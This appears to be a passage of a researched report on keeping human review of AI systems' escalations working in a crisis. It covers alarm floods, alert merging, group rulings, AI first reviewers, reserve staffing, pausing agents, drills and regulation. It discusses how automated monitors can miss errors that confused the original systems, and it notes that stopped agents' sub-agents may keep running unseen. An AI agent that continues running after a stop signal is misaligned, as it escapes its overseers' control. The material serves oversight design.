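When a compressor stops, low flow in the pipes beyond it is expected, but limits set for normal running still trigger an alarm for each low reading.

State-based alarms avoid alerting operators to conditions that are normal for the plant's current state. Engineers list the states a plant can be in, such as starting up, running normally and shutting down, and choose alarm limits for each. Software works out the current state from the plant's measurements and switches to the matching limits. After a compressor stops, for example, low flow no longer triggers an alarm, but flow that continues when it should have stopped still does.

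A city can have states too. Waymo's cars, for example, no longer need to escalate dark traffic lights in a region the company has marked as blacked out. But software may identify the wrong state. If it mistakes a burst pipe for a planned shutdown, it will hide the low readings that would have revealed the leak.

#### A test in a simulated ethylene plant

*Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022) tested state-based alarms and automation with 11 operators from a Canadian plant that makes ethylene, a raw material for plastics. In a detailed simulation, a refrigeration compressor stopped, and the operators had to isolate the plant by closing valves, shutting off pumps and burning excess gas in a flare. One valve they tried to close stayed open, although the screen showed it as closed, much as at Three Mile Island. The operators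 had to find the faulty valve while handling the shutdown.

With ordinary settings, the shutdown set off about 250 alarms, compared with about five under state-based settings. Operators had to make about 120 control moves by hand, or about eight when a program called safe park carried out the routine steps. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?*, which members of the research team wrote, gives these results:

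| Change | Workload that operators reported | Gas flared |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 alarms instead of 250 | Lower | About the same |
| About 8 moves instead of 120 | Lower | Lower |

The researchers measured flaring from the first alarm until the operator found the faulty valve, so the figure partly reflects how long the search took. Fewer alarms may have made little difference because the operators still had 120 moves to make, which is more than two and a half a minute even in the longest, 45-minute scenarios.

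The operators also knew in advance that a valve would fail, so they could look for it without help from the alarms. A flood of 250 alarms might do more harm when nobody expects a second fault. Their plant had used safe park for many years, so a newly installed program might help less.

The trade article reports that response time, workload and flaring fell by 35% to 70%. This range covers better alarms and automation together, so it doesn't show that fewer alarms alone would achieve such gains. The research paper's abstract reports that both changes affected workload and performance, but this result comes from a statistical test of the two outcomes combined, which can be positive when only one outcome changes. The paper's list of findings attributes lower workload and better performance to automation, but only lower workload to state-based alarms, which agrees with the table. However, the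 study had only 11 operators, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of alarms on flaring.

An earlier nuclear study also found that changes to alarms had little effect on performance. In *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000) tested six two-person crews with eight combinations of alarm display, reduction and suppression. Every crew handled the disturbances effectively, and few differences in performance were significant. The operators' opinions of the designs varied more than their results did. O'Hara and colleagues think all the alarm systems were fairly good and that crews made up for differences by getting information from other displays.

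An organisation that wants to protect its reviewers should therefore count the decisions they still have to make, as well as the messages they receive. An insurance claim still takes five minutes to judge when its alert is grouped with others. Automation helps more if it does part of the review. If software gathered the documents for each claim and cut the review from five minutes to three, the 20 reviewers could judge 400 claims an hour instead of 240.

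The safe park program follows a known emergency procedure, and its developers tested it on the simulator. Escalated cases usually have no such procedure, so preparing them is easier to automate than deciding them.

### Ranking and sorting the queue

Ranking puts the most urgent requests in front of people first. In the experiments at Louisiana State University, a display that grouped alarms by priority helped students respond faster when they received 20 alarms in ten minutes. Chemical Processing reports that professional operators gained less from it, although 80% preferred it. This may be because only 5% of their alarms were high priority, so even at 30 alarms in ten minutes they had one or two to find. Ranking is likely to help most when many urgent cases arrive at once.

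The ranks also have to be right. *Automatically and Adaptively Identifying Severe Alerts for Online Service Systems* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2020) describes engineers who rank alerts with hand-written rules and concentrate on the top level because they can't investigate the rest. It proposes software that identifies severe alerts and adapts as the service changes.

#### The Sasol trial

Sorting alarms by location can help people see what related alarms have in common. Sasol, a South African fuel and chemicals producer, tested this with 45 operators from four of its plants. In simulated alarm floods, an average of 110 alarms arrived every ten minutes. Most were repeats, with only about 30 distinct alarms in a typical flood.

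The researchers compared a traditional alarm list with two displays that also gave an overview of the plant. In a two-hour session, they taught operators to choose one area of the plant, view only its alarms, look for a pattern and acknowledge the alarms as a group. Operators who followed this strategy more closely identified more of the problems. That could be partly because better operators were more willing to adopt it.

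Many operators dropped the strategy and went back to reading one long list, as they did at work. Some thought they had done better with the list because they had noticed fewer alarms. The training had given them no feedback on their performance, so nothing corrected this impression.

*Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries* (Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues, 2014) tested a new alarm display with 24 operators. The operators responded to more events and made fewer false responses when they used the display with a strategy they had been taught than when they used the traditional list. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the display from that of the strategy.

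A reviewer with a filtered queue could make the same mistake as the Sasol operators and feel in control because most cases are hidden. The screen should at least show how many cases the filter has hidden and how long the oldest of them has waited.

### Merging alerts with one cause

Large online services have their own alarm floods, which engineers call alert storms. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022) describes one at Huawei Cloud that produced 2,751 alerts between 7 am and noon. Storms happened there weekly or even daily, and 17 of the 18 engineers interviewed said the storms greatly fatigued them.

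One fault can set off many alerts. If a storage service fails, so do the databases that rely on it, and then the programs that use those databases. Experienced engineers infer such a chain when one alert closely follows another and the service that raised the second depends on the one that raised the first.

Software can merge related alerts. A 2020 method, summarised in *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems* (2024), uses the statistics of extreme values to detect when a flood of alerts has begun. It then removes background noise, groups similar alerts and shows engineers a representative of each group. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, describes later methods that compare the meaning of alerts as well as their timing. Some also use a large language model, guided by the company's written procedures, to identify which alerts belong together.

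The reduction can be large. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* cites an analysis of a three-day alarm flood in which two main alarms would have been enough.

But a method can also discard alerts that engineers need. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on data from four services at a large internet company. The 2020 method removed about 90% of the alerts, including some critical ones. The researchers' own system removed about 95% and kept more of the critical alerts.

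To find noise, their system adds an imaginary alert that goes off every minute and measures how often each real alert occurs alongside it. An alert that nearly always accompanies the imaginary one is active almost all the time, so it is unlikely to signal a new failure. On one gaming platform, the system cut alerts from 300,000 a day to about 15,000. The average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21 after the company also introduced automatic summaries and better alert rules. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other improvements may have contributed.

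In the comparison, the researchers trained the system on six days of data and tested it on the next three, so the results don't show how it would perform in conditions missing from its training data. If engineers retrained the system on data from a month-long emergency, it could also start to discard the alerts caused by the emergency as noise, because they would be active almost every minute.

Yu and colleagues also had AI agents propose 1,174 changes to the rules that generate alerts. Engineers accepted 81% of the proposals to merge duplicate rules, but only 11% of those that added time-based conditions, such as ignoring a daily spike. Software can suggest rules to prune, but people still have to check the suggestions, preferably before a crisis.

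### One ruling for thousands of cases

Fixing the fault that caused an alert storm stops the alerts, but each escalated case still needs an answer. To merge escalations, reviewers have to make a group ruling, a single decision that software can apply to every case in the group.

Suppose the organisation in the example is an insurer, and a hard freeze has burst pipes across a region. Its AI systems defer because emergency plumbers are charging more than the systems have seen before. Of the 3,840 escalations in the four-hour crisis, 90% share this cause. Software groups these escalations by date, place and reason for doubt. Reviewers study a selection, including some that barely fit the group, and decide to accept bills up to 50% above the usual price in the affected area. They also list exceptions, such as a second claim for the same pipe. The systems then apply the ruling to every claim that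 meets its conditions and send the exceptions to reviewers for individual review.

This one ruling settles 3,456 cases. The other 384 arrive at 96 an hour, well within the team's capacity of 240 an hour. Reviewing the 3,456 individually would have taken 288 hours of work, so the insurer has time to make the ruling carefully. If ten reviewers spent the whole first hour on it, they would do 120 fewer ordinary reviews. The other ten could judge the 96 separate cases that arrived in that hour, and the ruling would then settle the 864 grouped claims that had arrived by then.

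An hour is too long for urgent cases. If every claim had a ten-minute deadline, 720 of the grouped claims would reach that deadline before the ruling was ready, and the systems would already have taken their default action on them.

How much grouping helps also depends on how many cases share a question. If only half did, 480 an hour would still need individual review. In this example, reviewers can keep up only if at least three-quarters of the cases share a question.

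#### When the ruling is wrong

If the ruling is wrong, all 3,456 claims are decided wrongly. Suppose that any decision, individual or group, has a 5% chance of being wrong. Separate decisions with independent errors would produce about 173 mistakes on average, and almost always between 135 and 210. A single ruling would produce the same average, but either none or all of the 3,456 decisions would be wrong. An insurer could limit the damage by applying the ruling to 100 claims first, or by delaying payments long enough to reverse them.

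The software can also put cases in the wrong group. A dishonest plumber's inflated bill may look just like an honest emergency charge. If 2% of the grouped claims don't belong there, about 69 are handled wrongly even when the ruling is right for the rest.

Without grouping, 2,880 cases would go unreviewed in the four hours. If the systems acted on their own decisions and 30% were wrong, as in the earlier comparison of default actions, they would make 864 errors. The group ruling leads to fewer errors on average, including the 69 misplaced claims, if its chance of being wrong is below about 23%.

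After working on the ruling and judging the 384 separate cases, the reviewers would still have time to examine 456 more during the crisis. They could use 150 of those reviews to check a random sample of the grouped claims, judging each without seeing the ruling. If the ruling were wrong for most claims, the error would show up within the first few. If 2% of the claims were in the wrong group, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Finding one inflated bill may give reviewers something to search for, such as the plumber's name, though it doesn't identify the others by itself.

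### Using AI as the first reviewer

An automated reviewer can investigate escalations before anyone sees them. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an AI agent that removes duplicate alerts from a system for running software, investigates the rest and sends the engineer a short brief. The brief first gives the alert's meaning and probable cause, then labelled evidence and suggested repairs. This could save a lot of time, but an engineer in a hurry may read only the top and accept the agent's diagnosis without checking the evidence.

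The language model that Yu and colleagues used also decides whether a person needs to hear about an alert. On data from one service, its decisions agreed with incident records 98.5% of the time. Without access to the company's internal documents, its accuracy fell to 86.5%, with nine times as many errors. Those documents may not cover an unfamiliar crisis. Overall accuracy can also hide missed failures, because if most alerts need no action, a filter can score well by escalating nothing.

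Some evidence suggests that AI help is less useful when many alarms arrive at once. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI assistant that detected faults early and suggested how to recover. In the two simpler scenarios, this group reacted and recovered faster than a group that had the same alarms and procedures but no assistant. In the alarm flood scenario, the only clear difference was that people with the assistant acknowledged more alarms.

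Prioritised alarms had the opposite pattern. They made little difference in the simpler scenarios, but in the flood, fewer people with them let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. However, Amazu and colleagues compared the groups with and without prioritised alarms in 31 ways, and one difference of that size could easily appear by chance.

Unlike people, automated reviewers don't tire, and an organisation with enough computing power can run more of them within minutes. They can also be more accurate. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people refused few of them. But the experiment didn't involve a crisis that had also confused the agent proposing the commands. An automated reviewer trained similarly to the systems it checks may misjudge the same unfamiliar conditions they do.

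Suppose 30% of the decisions the AI systems propose in the crisis are wrong, or 288 an hour. An automated reviewer approves the proposals it agrees with and sends the rest to people. If it misses 10% of the errors, it approves 29 wrong decisions an hour and sends the other 259 to people. Even if it sends them no correct decisions, that is slightly more than the team of 20 can judge.

Suppose that in half of the 288 cases, the crisis misleads the automated reviewer in the same way as it misled the original systems. The reviewer misses all 144 of those, along with 14 of the others, so 158 errors get through and people receive only 130 cases an hour. Their queue is shorter because the automated reviewer is missing more errors, but a manager who watched only the queue's length would conclude that it was working well.

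An automated reviewer is more likely to catch these errors if it has information the first system lacked, such as a utility's outage map or a current list of plumbers' prices. People should also check a random sample of the cases it approves, since those never appear in their queue.

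## How can review capacity be prepared and tested for a crisis?

Most organisations cannot keep enough reviewers on duty for a crisis, so they need a reserve of trained people and a plan for slowing their AI systems down. They need to test both at crisis load, because a team that reviews well on a quiet day may not cope with six times as many cases.

### How many reviewers a crisis takes

In the example of 1,000 AI systems and 20 reviewers, 960 escalations arrive each hour during the crisis. At five minutes each, they take 80 hours of work, so 80 reviewers would have to work without a pause to keep up. By the Erlang C formula, about 95 reviewers would keep the share of cases that have to wait close to the ordinary 6%. Holding utilisation at its ordinary level of 0.67 would take 120 reviewers, but the organisation doesn't need that many because a large team copes with bunched arrivals better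 than a small one.

Keeping 75 extra people on duty at all times would be very expensive. If one hour in 100 is a crisis hour, the organisation would pay for 7,500 hours of their time to get 720 more cases reviewed, or more than ten hours per case.

On-call staff cost less but arrive late. Suppose 75 of them join the team an hour into the four-hour crisis, when 720 cases are waiting. The larger team can judge 1,140 cases an hour, so it finishes clearing the backlog about ten minutes after the crisis ends. If the on-call staff start only when the crisis ends, clearing the backlog takes about three hours, compared with 36 hours for the usual 20 people. Late help is worth having for cases that can wait, but it can't help a case whose ten-minute deadline has already passed.

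The cheapest reserve is usually staff who can put off their other work, such as routine audits. They will probably be slower than regular reviewers. If they need ten minutes per case instead of five, judging the 720 cases an hour that the regular team can't reach will take 120 of them instead of 60. Regular practice would narrow the gap. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend having people make some decisions themselves to keep up their skills. An organisation could give some of those decisions to its reserves.

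Reviewers have to be trained before the crisis. In 2020, California's unemployment office took months to build up its phone staff. Training can also be a legal requirement. California now requires the remote assistants who advise driverless cars to be trained and certified for their tasks, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A robotaxi company therefore can't send untrained office staff to answer requests from its cars during a blackout.

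#### Borrowing reviewers from other organisations

Organisations could also lend each other reviewers. Suppose 14 insurers each have a team like the one in the example. On an ordinary day, each team could take on 56 more cases an hour before its utilisation reached 0.9. If a local flood overloads one insurer, the other 13 can take 728 cases an hour, just enough to cover the 720 that insurer can't handle. Lending doesn't help if a hard freeze hits all 14 at once, because each then has 720 cases an hour too many and no reviewers to spare.

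Sharing reviewers works best between organisations that the same event is unlikely to hit, such as insurers in different regions. But the more the insurers differ, the more training their reviewers need to judge each other's cases. A contractor that supplies standby reviewers can also run short if it promises the same 75 people to several clients who need them at once. Before signing, a client should ask who else would call on those reviewers in the same emergency.

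### Slowing the AI systems down

Instead of finding more reviewers, an organisation can send its existing reviewers fewer cases. In a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer based on the level of risk. If escalations exceed that maximum, the organisation must slow the AI agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers.

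During the crisis, each AI system in the example sends slightly less than one escalation an hour, so 20 reviewers can keep up with 250 systems. Pausing the other 750 would prevent 720 escalations an hour, but it would also stop about 11,300 decisions an hour that those systems were confident enough to make alone. That would be a large loss if most of those decisions would have been right.

Restricting what the systems may do can be much less disruptive. In the earlier example of a hard freeze, 90% of escalations concerned burst pipes. If the insurer stopped its systems from opening new burst-pipe claims, 96 escalations an hour would remain, and the systems could keep handling claims for thefts and car accidents. But the insurer would need another way to help customers with burst pipes quickly, such as sending plumbers.

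A pause may only postpone the work. Over four hours, the 750 paused systems would leave 48,000 cases untouched. If conditions have returned to normal when they restart, they will defer 1% of these, or 480. If they still have trouble with the cases, they will defer 6%, or 2,880, which is the same backlog that the pause prevented. Pausing therefore helps most when conditions will soon return to normal, when engineers can use the time to update the systems, or when the work isn't urgent. For example, an agent that tidies old records can stop for a day without much harm.

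The organisation should also restart the systems gradually. Even 480 extra escalations would take up the team's spare capacity for six hours.

Software probably has to decide when to pause systems, because in the crisis the backlog passes 40 cases in less than four minutes, and a manager may take longer than that to notice. The software could pause some systems when 40 cases are waiting and restart them when fewer than ten are. The gap between the two limits would keep the systems from constantly stopping and restarting.

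Reid and colleagues warn that when an agent is stopped, any other agents it has started can keep running unseen. They recommend passing the stop signal down to every agent in the chain and giving each one a time limit. They also want reviewers to have the power to stop an agent, take away its access to tools and undo actions it has prepared. Without that power, a reviewer can refuse an agent's requests but can't stop it from sending more.

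#### Limits that regulators set

Regulators can limit the size of a future surge by restricting how many systems a company runs. About 100 of Baidu's robotaxis suddenly stopped on the streets of Wuhan in March 2026. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that China then suspended new robotaxi licences and prevented companies from adding cars to their fleets.

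California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to be able to suspend or revoke a company's permit but not restrict it. When the robotaxi company Cruise had a series of disruptive incidents in August 2023, the DMV had to arrange a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. Under rules adopted in April 2026, set out in the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it can order a company to run fewer cars, cover a smaller area or operate for fewer hours. It can impose such limits immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

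### When the load grows every year

Hiring more reviewers gives only temporary protection if the ordinary load keeps growing by a steady percentage. *Flow-by-Flow* shows this with a short calculation. If the load grows at a rate g each year and an organisation multiplies its review capacity once by k, the increase delays overload by

ln(k) / ln(1 + g) years

If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays overload by 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3), and quadrupling it by only 5.3. Slowing the growth to 15% would nearly double the time left before the load exceeds capacity. Hiring can keep up indefinitely only if the number of reviewers also grows by 30% a year, which means almost 14 times as many after ten years.

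The paper models steady growth rather than sudden surges, and it assumes its growth rates instead of measuring them. It also focuses on institutions that must accept work from anyone. Japan's patent office, for example, received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. An organisation that runs its own AI systems has more control over its workload because it can decide how many to run.

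Steady growth also makes a later crisis much worse. After a year of 30% growth, the team in the example would receive 208 escalations an hour on an ordinary day, still within its capacity of 240. But a four-hour crisis on the same scale would bring 1,248 an hour and leave a backlog of 4,032. With room for only 32 extra cases an hour, the team would need 126 hours to clear it, more than five days, compared with a day and a half before the growth.

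Besides capping reviewers' hours, *Flow-by-Flow* proposes discouraging mass submissions by making anyone who exceeds an allowance spend time waiting, under a verified identity, for each extra submission. AI can write thousands of applications cheaply, but it can't wait in a person's place. In the paper's simulations, the scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with expanding review alone. In most simulations, this advantage disappeared if the scheme's effect on the load wore off within about six years.

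Such limits can also be challenged in court, as happened with a rule the US patent office adopted in 2007 to restrict the number of claims in an application. The office withdrew the rule in 2009 after the challenge. In a crisis review queue, making everyone wait equally would be a poor way to ration help, since a family with a flooded house may have the strongest reason to send a second request.

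### How to tell when reviewers are overloaded

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which AI agents do more than people can properly check. They warn that saturation can begin long before any failure gets through. They recommend tracking how long cases have been waiting, approvals per hour, time spent on each case, the escalation rate, how often reviewers override the AI system, and how many planted errors they catch.

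These measures are most useful together. Suppose 10% of the proposed decisions in the example are wrong on an ordinary day and 30% in the crisis. Careful reviewers catch 90% of the errors, and hurried ones catch 30%. Neither group overrides a correct decision.

| Measure | Ordinary day | Crisis, careful review | Crisis, hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations per hour | 160 | 960 | 960 |
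| Age of oldest waiting case after four hours | Under a minute | 3 hours | A few minutes |
| Decisions per reviewer per hour | 8 | 12 | 48 |
| Time per case | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 75 seconds |
| Decisions overridden | 9% | 27% | 9% |
| Planted errors caught | 90% | 90% | 30% |

A manager can detect the hurried team's problem from the time it spends on each case and the planted errors it misses. Waiting times and overrides alone would make the team appear to be doing well, because its queue is short and it overrides the same share of decisions as on any other day.

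The age of the oldest case is also a late warning for the careful team. After four hours, the oldest case has waited three hours, but a new case will wait 12, so the organisation should track the expected wait for new cases too.

### Testing review at crisis load

Airports use planted cases to test baggage screeners. Software adds a picture of a fictional weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. An insurer could similarly put false claims into its ordinary queue and tell reviewers the result straight away. The software must discard each planted claim so that an approval never leads to a payment. Planted cases can only test for kinds of mistakes that somebody has thought of, so a good score doesn't prove that reviewers would spot a new kind.

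Even 20 planted cases in one crisis hour can reveal a collapse in review quality. Reviewing them would take 100 of the team's 1,200 available minutes. If reviewers usually catch 18 of 20 and now catch 6, the drop is too large to be chance.

Reviewers may miss planted errors even on an ordinary day, as most of Anthropic's testers did. The test has to reproduce the load of 48 cases an hour for each reviewer, because researchers found in the alarm experiments that good results on an ordinary day don't show what would happen in a crisis.

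The organisation could do this without risking real cases by taking four of the 20 reviewers off the queue for an hour and giving each of them 48 old cases. The other 16 could still handle the ordinary load, at a utilisation of 0.83. Reid and colleagues suggest having people judge old cases with enough time and resources to find the right answers, then comparing those judgements with what reviewers catch under a realistic load. The difference is an estimate of how many errors reviewers miss under pressure. The estimate may be too low, because an hour's test doesn't tire people as a real crisis would, or too high, if reviewers take less care when they know that no customer is affected.

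#### Replaying past incidents

Reid and colleagues also recommend replaying near misses. A replay should keep the original arrival times, because 1,000 requests in ten minutes are much harder to handle than 1,000 spread over a day. If the fleet has doubled since the incident, the replay should contain twice as many requests.

A replay of a past crisis should include the things that failed alongside the AI systems. Reid and colleagues suggest testing agent systems with deliberate faults, such as delayed responses and unavailable services. A robotaxi company replaying the San Francisco blackout could slow the connection to its remote staff and have callers ring its emergency line at the same time. Since the next crisis will differ from the last, the company could also run the replay with half its staff missing.

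#### Full drills

A full drill can show whether on-call staff answer the phone, who has the authority to pause the AI systems, and whether the pause works. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that government departments rehearse withdrawing their AI agents' authority and measure how long the agents take to stop. During an overload, that delay adds to the queue. If pausing 750 systems took half an hour, they would send another 360 escalations in that time, which would take all 20 reviewers an hour and a half to clear.

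If staff know when a drill will happen, they will stay near their phones and the response will look faster than it would be in a crisis. A surprise drill is more realistic but disrupts other work. A reasonable compromise is to announce the week but not the hour.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, these people must be able to monitor a system and to detect and deal with anomalies. The paper points out that such rules specify what reviewers must do, but not how their capacity should keep pace with a growing workload. An organisation could appoint qualified overseers for every system and still leave three-quarters of its escalations unanswered in a crisis. A court might find this oversight inadequate, but the law sets no limit on cases per reviewer for it to apply.

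An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed this requirement and the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety law for driverless cars, and a bill to create one, the SELF DRIVE Act, was still a draft (Fortune, 2026). In March, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department complained that police and other responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" because they had to move stalled robotaxis themselves.

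California has gone further than the EU in setting response times. Its emergency-response rules for driverless cars took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Emergency calls must be answered within 30 seconds by someone who knows the car's situation. An emergency worker beside a car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through a two-way voice device. Those staff must be able to immobilise the car, and either move it as the emergency worker directs or let the worker move it.

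These time limits protect emergency workers but don't cover the cars' own requests for advice. A draft that the California DMV (2026) published in January required each company to describe how it decides how many remote assistants must be available at a given time, but the section on remote assistants set no minimum. During a surge, a company could meet the 30-second rule by moving assistants from the cars' queue to the telephones. More cars would then stay stuck, which could lead to more calls.

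California also requires companies to report when a car becomes immobilised in a traffic lane. They must say how long the stop lasted and whether several of their cars stopped at once, which should help regulators to spot a mass stall. However, a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve or drive the car. The California State Assembly's paper cites the San Francisco blackout as an example of the problem, but nearly all the long stops that day ended with the car driving on by itself, so companies would not have to report those stops.
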